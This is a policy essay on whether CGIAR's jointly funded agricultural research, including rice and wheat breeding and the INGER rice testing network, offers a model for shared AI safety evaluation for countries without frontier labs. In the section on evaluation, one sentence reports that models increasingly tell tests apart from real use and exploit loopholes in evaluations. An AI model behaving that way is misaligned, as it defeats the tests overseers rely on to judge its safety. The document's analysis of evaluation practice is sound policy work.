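# CGIAR as a model for shared AI safety evaluation: what pooled international research could offer countries without frontier labs

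## What CGIAR is, and why it is compared with AI safety testing

Most countries use AI systems built by companies abroad, and few can test those systems themselves. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, operate from a handful of countries. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) describes a "stark disparity" between countries that develop frontier AI and countries that mainly use it. Expertise in AI safety is also concentrated in a few institutions and regions.

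CGIAR is a partnership of international agricultural research centres that governments, foundations and development banks have jointly funded since 1971. Its name originally stood for Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research. The centres breed crops and study farming for developing countries, many of which could not support such research alone, and make the results openly available. A jointly funded network for AI testing would similarly build shared tests for countries that could not build their own. CGIAR has existed long enough to show what such an arrangement can deliver and how it can go wrong.

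Poorer countries can be exposed to AI's risks even if few of their people use it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts adoption above half the population in some countries and probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders, so national regulation may fail to protect even the country that adopts it. For example, someone abroad can use a model to help prepare a cyberattack on a country with few AI users.

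### What an AI safety evaluation involves

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI system for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour or weak safeguards. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) links nine governments and the European Union. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers the more routine kind of evaluation.

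Testing whether an AI model could help a criminal break into computer networks starts with choosing that risk and defining what would count as evidence of it. "Good at hacking" is too vague to measure, so an evaluator might test whether the model can find the security flaw in a given piece of code. This narrower definition also limits what the result can show, since a model that finds flaws in short programs may be no help in attacking a bank's network.

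The evaluator then chooses the test tasks, either by writing new ones or by using a public benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. Public benchmarks are cheap but become less useful over time. Once every leading model scores near the top, the benchmark no longer separates them, and a model that was trained on the questions will score higher than its ability warrants. If a set has too few questions, scores depend too much on chance.

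The evaluator then has to get the model to perform at its best, a step known as capability elicitation. A model may refuse a question, misunderstand it or do badly because the prompt suits a different model. An evaluator who stops there will report that the model lacks an ability it actually has. The usual remedy is to adjust the prompts over several runs and record every change. Too much adjustment fits the setup so closely to the test that the score is a poor guide to performance on anything else. In a safety test, missing an ability is usually the worse mistake, because criminals will also try more than one prompt.

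Multiple-choice questions are simple to score. For open-ended answers, evaluators write a marking guide, and another language model often does the marking. NAAIMES advises checking the model's marks against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automation leads evaluators to test what a machine can easily grade, which may not be what they set out to measure.

The last step is the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), says informed decisions require good reporting and asks evaluators to give enough detail for others to understand and trust the result. That detail matters most to a country that took no part in the test, because it may see only the report.

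All this takes specialists and computing power. Every extra question or repeated run adds to the cost. NAAIMES expects outside evaluators to be short of resources, but leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice. Evaluators also need access to the model. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published. For other models, the developer controls what a tester may see and do, and Ho and colleagues expected that an international safety research project could struggle to get adequate access.

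The NAAIMES guide covers only existing automated tests, mostly tests of ability. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies that measure how much a model helps people do a task compared with, for example, an internet search. Both are closer to the harms that governments worry about. A country that mastered everything in the guide could measure much of what a model can do and still not know whether its safeguards hold. The tests would also need updating. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so somebody has to keep paying for upkeep.

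### Why countries underfund shared tests

Once a test method is published, one country can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily keep other countries from using it. Economists call something with both properties a public good. An international public good is one that many countries can use at once but no single country has enough reason to pay for. Crop varieties and test methods can both be international public goods. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the knowledge from the resources needed to produce it. The knowledge is easy to share, but computing power and skilled people are scarce, and a specialist who spends a month on one government's tests cannot spend that month on another's.

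Suppose ten countries would each gain 3 from a suite of tests that costs 12 to build. A country that built it alone would lose 9, so none would do so. If all ten split the cost equally, each would pay 1.2 and come out 1.8 ahead, for a total gain of 18.

Agreement is still fragile. A country that expects the other nine to go ahead without it does better by paying nothing, since it keeps the full 3 instead of 1.8. The nine would still find the suite worth building at 1.33 each, and five would still gain 0.6 each after paying 2.4. Four would only break even, and three would each have to pay 4 for a benefit of 3. If seven of the ten wait for others to pay, the suite does not get built, although it would be worth 30 to the group.

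The calculation changes when one country has far more at stake than the rest. A country that stood to gain 15 would pay the whole 12, and the others could use the result for free. Blomquist and colleagues discuss this case using the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group", which means actors with enough resources and incentive to supply a public good whatever others do. They suggest that great powers might contribute to AI safety in this way while setting standards that mainly serve their own interests. The other nine countries would then have free tests designed for another country's concerns.

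AI tests don't fit the theory perfectly, because questions that circulate freely can end up in a model's training data. NAAIMES notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. The method can therefore be open to everyone while the questions are shared only among members. That makes the questions a club good, meaning that many can use them at once but the owners can exclude outsiders. A network meant for countries without frontier labs would have to decide who can join.

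Some objections apply to the whole approach. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and the states that host them, so that the firms creating the risk do less safety work. They also note that some safety work makes AI systems more capable, which gives rival governments a reason not to share it, though they list testing protocols among the parts that are easier to separate from such advances. The concern about responsibility is a good argument for making developers pay, but a weaker one against shared testing, since a government may want a second opinion however much the developer has spent.

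### How CGIAR began and how it is organised

CGIAR took over research that was already under way. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines in 1960, and in 1966 they reorganised an older Mexican programme as the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center. Two more centres followed in 1967, in Nigeria and Colombia, for the crops of the African and American tropics. New wheat and rice varieties from the two older centres were spreading fast across Asia, but the foundations could no longer afford the network they had created. Each foundation was paying $3 million a year when the four centres' core budgets came to $10 million, according to *The CGIAR at 40* (Özgediz 2012), an institutional history by a long-serving member of CGIAR's secretariat.

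In October 1969 Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, wrote to the heads of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the United Nations Development Programme. He proposed that the three institutions organise long-term support for the centres, perhaps through a consortium or an international research fund. The resulting group first met formally on 19 May 1971, and seventeen delegations said they were ready to join. They preferred the term "consultative group" to "consortium" because it sounded less binding on donors.

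CGIAR's funding arrangement was less binding. Donors discussed priorities together, but each decided for itself what to fund, a principle known inside CGIAR as donor sovereignty. There were no quotas and no common fund. In the ten-country example, each country could pay 1.2, 3 or nothing. Özgediz thinks this freedom made CGIAR attractive to aid agencies.

The centres also kept their independence. Each had its own legal identity and international board, while CGIAR itself was not a legal entity for decades. The Food Security Leadership Council's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026) puts the current number of centres at 15 and the return on CGIAR's crop breeding at ten to one. The paper was written by long-standing supporters of CGIAR who want it reformed.

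Most of the donors' representatives were not scientists, so the founders set up a Technical Advisory Committee to advise the donors on where research was lacking, which proposals deserved closer study and how well existing programmes worked. Half its members came from developed countries and half from developing ones, and all served as individuals rather than as delegates of their governments. Developing countries also had a small voice among the donors, through five governments that were chosen to represent regions and sat in the group for two years at a time.

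The centres depend on national agricultural research systems, which are countries' own public crop research and breeding bodies, to reach farmers. A centre produces breeding lines, which are candidate varieties not yet released to farmers, and the national bodies adapt them to local conditions and release the ones that do well. Where those bodies are weak, little of the shared research reaches farmers. The World Bank's *The CGIAR at 31* (2003) found that many governments and their donors had failed to invest in national systems. Donors had then turned to the international centres to fill the gap, which pulled the centres towards local work and away from research that many countries could use.

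The same division of labour would arise in AI testing. One well-made suite of tests may be enough for everybody, but each country still needs people who can run it on the system its ministries plan to buy and who can tell when it misses a local problem. Joint funding can supply the suite but cannot by itself supply those people, and CGIAR's experience suggests that a shared institution will come under pressure to substitute for them.

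### The funding windows

In 2010, about forty years after CGIAR began, its funders opened a trust fund at the World Bank to pool their money. Money now reaches the centres through three "windows" in that fund or directly from funders, which CGIAR's 2021 glossary calls bilateral funding. CGIAR defines the windows by who decides how to use the money.

| Channel | Who chooses what the money is for | Where the money goes |
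|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | All funders together, through the CGIAR Council | CGIAR as a whole |
| Window 2 | One funder, choosing among programmes that the funders have jointly approved | A named programme |
| Window 3 | One funder, which defines the project with its partners, in line with CGIAR's strategy | A project at a particular centre |
| Bilateral | One funder, by agreement with a centre | The centre directly, outside the trust fund |

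Pooled funding means Windows 1 and 2. Window 2 is a compromise, because the funder chooses a shared programme but the money is combined with other money there. Window 3 money passes through the same trust fund but isn't pooled in any useful sense. The designers had planned only the two pooled windows, and according to Özgediz they added the third because donors wanted to keep funding particular centres. They meant to review it after two years, but it still exists. The Food Security Leadership Council estimates that only about a third of CGIAR's funds go to the network as a whole or to its established programmes.

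Suppose each of the ten countries does contribute 1.2, but earmarks it, so the money can be spent only on what that country names. One names election misinformation, another names malware, and so on. The total is still 12 and nobody is free-riding, but the money funds ten separate projects of 1.2 each instead of the suite.

### Four questions for every case

Although they have little in common on the surface, a rice trial and a chatbot test can be usefully compared by asking who pays, who decides, who supplies the material to be tested, and who can use the result.

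Breeding programmes and AI test suites both lose value if funding stops halfway, so a large two-year grant may achieve less than a modest ten-year one.

Funders can usually influence what researchers study, but they can also leave that choice to a scientific committee, as CGIAR's donors largely did in the early years. Countries that contribute little money have a say only if the rules give them one.

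Crops and AI differ most in the supply of material to test. CGIAR's centres breed their own lines and hold large public crop collections in 11 genebanks, so they can test a great deal of material without a company's permission. An AI testing network would own no frontier models and, except for open-weight ones, would depend on the firms that make them for access. A firm can refuse, delay or set conditions.

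A country needs both permission and resources to use shared test methods and results. Anyone may be free to read a published method, but a ministry without evaluators or computing power gets little from it, much as a country without plant breeders gets little from experimental seed. Governments may also keep some results of their tests to themselves, because a detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail would help the people those safeguards are meant to stop.

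## Rice and wheat varieties: how shared research reached farmers

CGIAR's reputation rests largely on rice and wheat. From the 1960s, farmers across much of Asia and Latin America replaced tall traditional varieties with short, high-yielding ones, a change known as the Green Revolution. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) and the Mexican programme that became the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) had both sent high-yielding varieties abroad by 1965, six years before CGIAR existed. The foundations funded these first breakthroughs, and CGIAR's joint funding later kept the work going and extended it to other crops.

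### From a cross to a farmer's field

Tall rice and wheat plants tend to topple when farmers fertilise them heavily, so breeders wanted a shorter, stiffer plant that would put more of its energy into grain. At IRRI they made the first successful crosses in 1962, fertilising one variety with pollen from another, then selected the best offspring over several generations. One cross became IR8, the first rice variety to spread on a huge scale. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) puts IRRI's first release to national research programmes in 1965.

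India already had a rice programme, but around 1960 it made no more than a few dozen crosses a year. IRRI's breeders averaged more than 2,500 a year in the institute's early years, and they could use large collections of traditional varieties from many countries. Most crosses don't produce a useful variety, so a programme on that scale had a much better chance of finding one.

The Rockefeller Foundation's wheat breeders in Mexico first worked on resistance to leaf rust, a fungal disease, and began breeding shorter plants in the mid-1950s. Norman Borlaug, their lead scientist, took seed to India in 1963, and India released two of the Mexican varieties in 1965. By 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheats. By 1977–78 that area had doubled, to about two-thirds of those countries' wheat land.

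The centres gave away finished varieties and "nurseries", sets of promising experimental lines for researchers elsewhere to grow and compare. IRRI's international testing network, which dates from 1975, grew out of this kind of exchange. Farmers could keep part of a harvest as seed and sell or give it to neighbours, so a good variety could spread even where government services were poor.

The later stages are well documented for a more recent rice variety, Swarna-Sub1. IRRI's scientists made it by breeding a gene called SUB1 into Swarna, a variety already popular in eastern India. The gene allows the plant to survive more than two weeks under water, with almost no change in yield or grain quality. India's Central Rice Research Institute evaluated Swarna-Sub1 and released it in August 2009. Public and private seed companies helped to spread it, and central and state governments distributed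 seed through their food programmes, according to Rice Today's *Swarna-Sub1 Odisha's food for a goddess*. Rice Today's *Indian farmers adopt flood-tolerant rice at unprecedented rates* reports that state governments gave farmers in flood-prone areas 70,000 five-kilogram packets. IRRI publishes the magazine, so "unprecedented" is IRRI's description of its own variety's adoption.

The speed in this case was unusual. A new rice variety may need four to five years of field tests before release and another two to three to reach farmers, according to a news report, Global Issues' *CLIMATE CHANGE* (2010). Swarna took 25 years to cover six million hectares, and IRRI hoped Swarna's successor would do so in five. AI developers replace models much faster than farmers replace rice varieties, so a testing network that needed six to eight years to get a method into use would be testing systems that most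 people had abandoned.

National breeders also use the centres' lines as parents for their own varieties. In Vietnam, for example, breeders used an IRRI line in their work on salt-tolerant rice. Vietnam has released 58 stress-tolerant rice varieties since 2000, and CGIAR classes 21 of them as related to IRRI material.

### Who paid for which step

| Step | What it involves | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|
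| Crossing and selection | Combining parents and choosing among their offspring | The international centre |
| Distribution of lines | Sending seed and information to national programmes | The international centre |
| Local trials | Growing the lines beside the varieties farmers already use | The country |
| Further crossing | Adding traits that local farmers or cooks want | The country |
| Release | Approving a variety for sale and planting | The country |
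| Seed multiplication | Growing successive crops to produce enough seed | The country and seed companies |
| Adoption | Buying seed, and often fertiliser and water as well | Farmers, sometimes with a subsidy |

The boundary between international and national work has moved over time. IRRI once supplied only field-tested lines of flood-tolerant rice, but by 2010, as Global Issues reported, it was also helping Indian agencies and seed companies multiply and distribute the seed. In Vietnam, an international rice consortium ran local trials and introduced promising varieties into the seed system. Such help gets a variety to farmers sooner, but the World Bank's evaluators criticised this drift into national work.

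Even with that help, countries pay most of the cost. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) puts CGIAR's total cost from 1960 to 2010 at $59.7 billion and public agricultural research by developing countries at $2,569 billion, about 43 times as much. Elsewhere it gives a ratio of 15 to 1. The national figure includes research on livestock, forestry and much else besides rice and wheat. Still, international breeding was not a replacement for a government's own research spending.

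### How far the varieties spread

By 2020, farmers were using CGIAR-related crop technologies on at least 221 million hectares in at least 92 countries, according to the most recent global count, which Keith Fuglie and Ruben Echeverria published in *World Development* in 2024. The economic gain was about $47 billion a year, or a little over $200 a hectare, and totaled $1,334 billion since 1961. India, China and Nigeria gained most, according to CGIAR's summary of the study, *New report* (2024).

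"CGIAR-related" covers technologies that national bodies developed with the centres, so the $47 billion is the value of joint work. Seed World's *CGIAR Delivers $47B per Year Benefit* (2024) identifies the two researchers as employees of the US Department of Agriculture and the Gates Foundation, which also funds CGIAR.

Estimates of the area planted with improved varieties depend on correctly identifying what is growing there. Fuglie and Echeverria drew on seed sales, surveys of farmers and experts, and DNA samples from fields. Farmers often misidentify their own crops. In *Varietal Identification in Household Surveys*, Kosmowski, Aragaw and colleagues compared what sweet potato growers in southern Ethiopia said with DNA from the leaves. Twenty per cent of farmers called a local variety improved, and 19 per cent called an improved variety local. Showing farmers visual aids improved their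 answers, but the survey still gave a much lower adoption rate than the DNA did.

Researchers can identify a variety by comparing a plant sample's DNA with a reference library of known varieties. CGIAR's Standing Panel on Impact Assessment (SPIA) has used this method in several countries. Its survey in Vietnam, which CGIAR says covered 766 rice-growing households, took its sample from the country's national survey of living standards, so it did not depend on farmers whom breeders already knew. SPIA's *DNA Fingerprinting for Crop Varietal Identification* (2020) reports that, where DNA results exist to check them, older estimates of adoption were sometimes too low but in many cases too high. The estimate of 221 million hectares could therefore be quite inaccurate.

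Ethiopian wheat offers firmer evidence. Researchers sampled about 4,000 plots in a nationally representative survey and found that 47 per cent were planted with varieties no more than ten years old, according to African Farming's *Rust-resistant bread wheat varieties widely adopted in Ethiopia, reveals study*. They matched over 94 per cent of plots to a known variety. Four of the most widely grown varieties were recent rust-resistant wheats from the breeding programmes of Ethiopia's national institute and CIMMYT. The survey shows that farmers adopted the partnership's varieties within about a decade, but it does not measure how much more wheat they harvested as a result.

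### What the research returned

Economists compare the gains with the spending using a benefit-cost ratio, which divides the present value of benefits by the present value of costs. Calculating present value means converting money from different years to its equivalent in a single year. At the 5 per cent interest rate that Alston and colleagues use, a dollar gained or spent in 1970 counts as about nine dollars in 2016.

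A review of 115 studies of CGIAR research was able to convert 203 ratios from 78 of them to a common basis. The ratios ranged from 0.6 to 230. The median was 9.5, but a few very large values raised the mean to 26.3. A statistical model that allowed for differences in crop, method and other features of the studies predicted a ratio of 12.0 for CGIAR research (95 per cent confidence interval 9.0 to 15.8). The ratio for national research in developing countries was 9.9 (8.6 to 11.4), which is not statistically different. Leaving out the highest fifth of the estimates lowered the two ratios to 6.7 and 6.4.

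*Payoffs to a half century of CGIAR research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2022, *American Journal of Agricultural Economics*) reports a summary benefit-cost ratio of 10 to 1 and suggests that the true ratio generally lies between 5 and 15.

The confidence interval measures how closely the published estimates agree after the model adjusts them. Averaging the studies does not remove the bias if most of them err in the same direction, and there are reasons to suspect that they do. Evaluators tend to study successes. Alston and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against extending the ratio to everything CGIAR does. Of their 203 estimates, 188 concern crops, five concern natural resources and one concerns livestock, although CGIAR has spent heavily outside crop breeding.

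Agricultural research takes decades to pay off and its results cross borders, but many studies assume short delays and ignore what a country learned from its neighbours. Both assumptions tend to inflate the estimated return. Alston and colleagues contrast two studies of African research that made such assumptions with one by Nin-Pratt and Magalhães (2018), who allowed for longer delays and knowledge from abroad. They found an average ratio of 4 to 1 for public agricultural research across 71 countries.

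The SoAR Foundation, which campaigns for agricultural research, paid for the 2020 report. Its stated aims included encouraging donors to renew their support as far as the evidence warranted. Fuglie and Gollin both sat on its review team, and Gollin had earlier served on SPIA, so the main estimates come from a small circle of economists who review one another's work. These ties don't make the estimates wrong. Alston and colleagues bluntly criticize weak studies, including one that put CGIAR's return above 200 to 1, and much of the case against their headline result comes from their own reservations. The World Bank's evaluators also concluded in 2003 that CGIAR's research on farm productivity had reduced poverty substantially, though the Bank was a major donor.

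### How much of the credit is CGIAR's

One way to account for the preference for successes is to compare the benefits of successful projects with the cost of all projects. Alston and colleagues projected total benefits of $1,783 billion through 2020 from nine large projects on wheat, rice, potatoes, sweet potatoes, beans and cassava. They compared this with the $59.7 billion that CGIAR spent on all its work from 1960 to 2010, including failed and unevaluated projects.

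Alston and colleagues credited half the gain to public research and half of that to CGIAR, because farmers had also used more fertiliser and other inputs and national researchers had done much of the work. CGIAR's quarter of the $1,783 billion gain is about $446 billion, which divided by $59.7 billion gives a ratio of roughly 7.5 to 1. Crediting CGIAR with the whole gain would give about 30 to 1.

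Crediting half the benefits to the centres and half to national systems is a convention in this field, not a measurement. Alston and colleagues say it is hard to find evidence for an even split, given how much more the national systems spend. If CGIAR's share is a tenth, its benefits fall to $178 billion and its benefit-cost ratio to 3 to 1.

The total also depends heavily on a single study of rice in South and South-East Asia, which accounts for $1,173 billion of the $1,783 billion. The second row below excludes that study and leaves the costs unchanged.

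| Benefits counted | Half credited to CGIAR | A quarter | A tenth | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine projects | 14.9 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 | 3.3% |
| Without the largest rice study | 5.1 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 | 9.8% |

The bottom row is too low because it assigns no value to Asian rice, which was among CGIAR's greatest successes. Every figure in the table also leaves out whatever CGIAR achieved beyond these nine projects. The research therefore very probably paid for itself, but the evidence is not enough to determine whether the benefits were three times the cost or ten. An earlier review, Raitzer (2003), included only transparent studies that made a credible case for cause and effect. It found a similar range, from 1.9 to 1 on its most cautious assumptions to 17.3 to 1 on its most generous.

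Some researchers divide the credit by pedigree. Byerlee and Moya (1993), whose wheat study is one of the nine, gave CIMMYT 85 per cent of the credit for a variety that came from a CIMMYT cross and 50 per cent for one with a CIMMYT parent. CIMMYT's average share was 49 per cent. This method is better than guessing, but a pedigree shows only where a plant's genes came from and omits much of the work of testing, releasing and spreading a variety.

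Dividing the credit by spending gives an even odder result. CGIAR would get only 2.3 per cent, and its ratio of benefits to costs would drop to about 0.7 to 1, because the benefits of just nine projects would be compared with the cost of all public agricultural research in the developing world.

Alston and colleagues tried a third approach, which treats CGIAR and its partners together. They valued all the growth in farm productivity in developing countries since 1961, credited half of it to public research, and divided that by the combined spending of CGIAR and national systems. The combinations of dates they thought most reasonable gave benefit-cost ratios of 7.6 and 8.6 to 1. They offer this only as a crude check, and it agrees with the other results partly because it also starts from an assumed share of one half.

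India would have had no Swarna-Sub1 to release without IRRI, and few farmers would have planted it without Indian trials and seed programmes. Because both partners were necessary, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. Most estimates of the returns to CGIAR research measure work done jointly with national researchers, so the similar returns to CGIAR and national research are a poor guide to which of them a donor should fund. Alston and colleagues argue that CGIAR and national research cannot replace each other.

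The value of AI testing would be even harder to establish. Economists can weigh a harvest and price it, but they can't measure a cyberattack that never happened because testers found a weakness in time. A finance ministry can take a 10 to 1 return on crop breeding as evidence that international research can pay well, but it would learn almost nothing about the return on AI testing.

### Effects on whole economies

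Gollin and colleagues asked what would have happened if the new varieties had arrived later. They used differences in when each crop's high-yielding varieties came out. Rice, wheat and maize had them first, while sorghum, millet and most root crops did not get them until the 1980s or later. In 90 developing countries, they compared the yields of crops that had new varieties with those of crops in the same country and year that did not. Bad weather or a new road would affect both groups, so the comparison largely removes such influences. Before the release dates, the two groups had followed similar trends. Afterwards, yields of some crops grew up to 1.3 percentage points a year faster.

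They then combined these gains with each country's crop mix before the Green Revolution. Suppose new varieties raise rice yields by 60 per cent and cassava yields by 10 per cent. A country that had grown only rice has an expected gain of 60 per cent, and one whose output had been half rice and half cassava has 35 per cent. The figure is based on the old crop mix, so it does not depend on how well a government later ran its economy. Across all the countries, the new varieties raised food crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010.

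Countries with larger expected gains also grew richer. Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have reduced income per head in the developing world in 2010 by 17 per cent, or $1,273. The extra grain alone does not explain the whole effect. Higher yields also let workers leave farming for more productive jobs. Birth rates fell too, and the resulting rise in the share of people of working age accounts for about a fifth of the income gain.

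A 2019 draft by Gollin and colleagues implied that the new varieties had added $14 trillion to the developing world's income in 2010 alone. Alston and colleagues doubted this figure, which was 20 times their own estimate of the value of all farm productivity growth. They suspected that the draft overstated how much national income responds to yields and credited new varieties with gains from fertiliser, water and machinery. Gollin and colleagues revised the paper substantially before publication, and they warn that their figure for a world with no Green Revolution is highly uncertain. The release dates are strong evidence that the varieties raised yields. The evidence that higher yields raised national income is weaker, because countries that grew rice and wheat may have differed from the rest in other ways that helped their economies.

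The study also does not isolate what joint funding achieved, because it estimates the effect of high-yielding varieties from all sources, the earliest of which predate CGIAR.

### Who gained less, and who lost

Some of the benefits went to the countries that funded CGIAR. Alston and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which the gains to American farming from CGIAR-bred wheat and rice were enough to cover the cost of the entire CGIAR system. CGIAR itself puts the benefit to British wheat farmers at £193 million a year or more. The 10 to 1 ratio excludes these gains to donor countries.

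Farmers who did not adopt the new varieties could end up worse off, because the price of grain falls when many farmers harvest more. If the price falls by 20 per cent, a farmer whose harvest has risen by 40 per cent still earns 12 per cent more from sales, but a neighbour whose harvest has not changed earns 20 per cent less. In its summary of the 2024 study, CGIAR acknowledges that farmers who were unable or unwilling to adopt may have lost income, although it also says virtually all households in the target countries benefited from greater access to food. Many small farmers buy food as well as sell it, so the same family can lose income and benefit from cheaper food, but the benefit does not necessarily make up for the loss.

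Alston and colleagues believe that most of the gains went to the poor, because poor people grow and eat staple crops. They did not measure how the gains were distributed.

The largest gap is between regions. From 1961 to 2016, farm output per unit of land, labour and other inputs rose 164 per cent in Asia and the Pacific but only 29 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. In the late 1990s, modern varieties covered about 22 per cent of the land under Africa's main food crops, according to SPIA (2014).

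Part of the explanation is that breeders of rice, wheat and maize could start from decades of research in rich countries, while breeders of cassava, sorghum and millet, which matter much more in Africa, had far less to build on. The early varieties also did best on irrigated land with plenty of fertiliser. Weak national research made the problem worse. After inflation, a third of Africa's national research systems spent less in 2015 than in 2000.

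Published returns on CGIAR's African research are nevertheless high, with a median of 17.3 to 1 across 47 estimates. Some projects there did produce very large benefits, including a campaign against the cassava mealybug, an insect pest, which produced about $44 billion in benefits across 27 countries. But evaluators may have mostly chosen successful projects, which would explain why published returns are so high in the region where productivity grew least.

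Africa also relies most on the international centres. CGIAR-related varieties make up 60 per cent of the improved varieties in use in sub-Saharan Africa, against 42 per cent in Latin America and 36 per cent in Asia, according to *Economic Impact of CGIAR Crop Improvement Technologies*, a summary by JIRCAS, Japan's international agricultural research centre. Asian and Latin American countries built their own breeding programmes and came to need the centres less. If an AI testing network only published its methods, countries would probably divide in a similar way, so the network would have to budget for training and local staff from the start.

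## The international rice testing network: shared evaluation since 1975

Since 1975, countries have tested one another's rice through a network that IRRI runs from the Philippines. The network was called the International Rice Testing Program until 1989 and is now the International Network for Genetic Evaluation of Rice (INGER). Members submit breeding lines, IRRI sends them out in standard trial sets, and research stations in dozens of countries grow the same lines and report how they performed. No other program in CGIAR's history has come closer to a shared evaluation service, and INGER has kept running for thirty years since its original funding ended.

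Breeders need trials in many places because a line's yield depends on where it grows. One line might yield six tonnes a hectare on irrigated land but two on salty soil, while another yields four on both. Their averages are identical, but a breeder with good irrigation should choose the first and a breeder in a salty delta the second. Plant scientists call this genotype-by-environment interaction, and IRRI cannot measure it on its own farm.

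A country that tests alone also gets few breeding lines from abroad. Halil Sürek, a Turkish breeder who has grown the network's trials since 1979, told Rice Today (2015) that foreign breeding material is hard to get. Turkey has bred five varieties from the material INGER sent.

### How a line goes through the network

IRRI's *INGER (International Network for Genetic Evaluation of Rice)* describes the current procedure. A public research body nominates a line that it bred and owns, and signs a standard transfer agreement. *CGIAR Operations under the Plant Treaty Framework* (López Noriega, Halewood and colleagues, 2019) explains that the agreement comes from an international treaty on plant genetic resources, in force since 2004, whose members share access to 64 crops and forages. The nominating body may not restrict other members' use of the line, including commercial use. If it tries to,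 IRRI asks it to change the agreement or returns the seed at the sender's expense.

IRRI then multiplies the seed and tests it for disease under Philippine quarantine rules, because the network could spread fungi along with good rice lines. Rice Today lists about 12 steps for incoming seed and about ten more before it leaves. Some trial sets are for a type of farmland, such as irrigated, rainfed or upland fields. Others expose the plants to a particular disease, pest or stress, such as blast (a fungal disease), the brown planthopper, drought, flooding or salt.

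Members choose the sets they want six to eight months before sowing and arrange their own import permits. With the seed, IRRI supplies a field layout, data sheets and a common scale for rating the plants. Without that scale, two stations could give the same score to very different amounts of disease. Each station grows the lines, picks those that do well and sends its measurements back. IRRI analyses the results and publishes annual reports, according to IRRI's *INGER@40* (2014), a brochure for the network's anniversary.

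A member can put a promising line straight into its national approval system or cross it with local varieties. The seed is free, but *Conservation and Use of Rice Germplasm* (Jackson and Lettington, 2003) notes that countries pay to run the trials. Companies and individual farmers cannot take part. The network also excludes traditional varieties, wild rice and genetically modified or gene-edited lines.

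### What came of the trials

By 2015, according to Rice Today, scientists at more than 600 stations in 85 countries had evaluated about 55,500 entries, and 74 countries had released more than 1,120 of the tested lines as varieties. Breeders had also used the network's material in more than 20,000 crosses, which led to another 1,129 varieties in 21 countries. IRRI now gives totals of more than 70,000 lines and 1,300 varieties.

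On the 2015 figures, about one entry in fifty became a variety. An external panel that reviewed IRRI in 1998 counted 42,000 lines tested and 429 released, or about one in a hundred, in its report in FAO's *Research Divisions and Services*. Those 429 lines had become 618 varieties, because several countries sometimes released the same line. Some entries were repeats from earlier years, so the success rate is approximate. Much of a trial's purpose is to weed out unsuitable lines, so a low rate is not a fault in the network.

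Smaller and newer breeding programmes relied on INGER most. IRRI traces 73 per cent of Nepal's rice releases to it directly or indirectly, 72 per cent of Myanmar's and 51 per cent of Cambodia's. The brochure puts India at 43 per cent, but that figure covers only varieties introduced through the network. The gap would narrow if it also included Indian varieties with INGER parents, as the Nepalese figure appears to. IRRI's website puts India at 25 per cent of high-yielding varieties. All these figures count varieties rather than the area planted with each, which may range from almost nothing to a million hectares.

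Even strong national programmes relied heavily on breeding material from elsewhere. An earlier external review of IRRI, in FAO's *International Programmes*, found that 400 of the 797 rice varieties released since 1981 had come through the network or had parents that did. Fewer than 8 per cent of new varieties since 1970 were purely national work. Starting from another programme's advanced line can save a country up to five years, according to Rice Today, and a programme with no facilities for crossing plants can still release varieties.

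China has both drawn on the exchange and contributed to it. Its breeders used at least 2,500 INGER entries as parents or as sources of traits such as disease resistance, and China nominated about 560 of its own varieties for others to test. From 1981 to 2012, its farmers planted INGER material on a cumulative 16.6 million hectares and harvested an extra 6.2 million tonnes of rice. In its brochure and on its website, IRRI values the extra rice at $53 million, or less than $9 a tonne, which is far too low a price for rice. IRRI probably left out a zero, since the head of China's national rice institute gave Rice Today a figure of $530 million, or about $85 a tonne.

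The trials also produced knowledge that no single country could have gathered. When the same lines resist a disease in one place but not in another, scientists learn that the disease has different strains. FAO's earlier review credits INGER with a large amount of such information on pests and diseases, and with data that helped researchers model how weather affects rice.

Rice Today reports that Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin, in *Genetic Resources, International Organizations, and Improvement in Rice Varieties* (1997), estimated that an average new rice variety adds $2.5 million a year to the world economy, in 1990 dollars. They treated the gain as permanent, on the grounds that each later variety builds on it. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $2.5 million a year forever has a present value of $25 million.

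Multiplying that figure by 1,120 would overstate INGER's contribution, because some of those lines would have reached the same countries by another route. According to USDA Economic Research Service's *Crop Genetic Resources*, Evenson and Gollin also estimated that without INGER, countries would have released 20 fewer improved varieties and lost $1.9 billion in production over 20 years. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate of $2.5 million a year per variety, because 20 varieties earning that much for 20 years would bring in $1 billion, even before discounting. The $1.9 billion must therefore rest on other assumptions, and it is safer to conclude that the network was worth a great deal than to rely on either number.

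### How the funding ran down

Farmers and consumers receive those gains, and the institute that packs the seed earns nothing from them, so INGER has always needed donors. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) was its main donor from 1975 to 1996.

The network was at its largest in 1985. FAO's earlier review compares that year with 1991:

| | 1985 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial sets sent | 1,707 | 856 |
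| Types of trial | 30 | 25 |
| Entries included | 2,736 | 1,927 |
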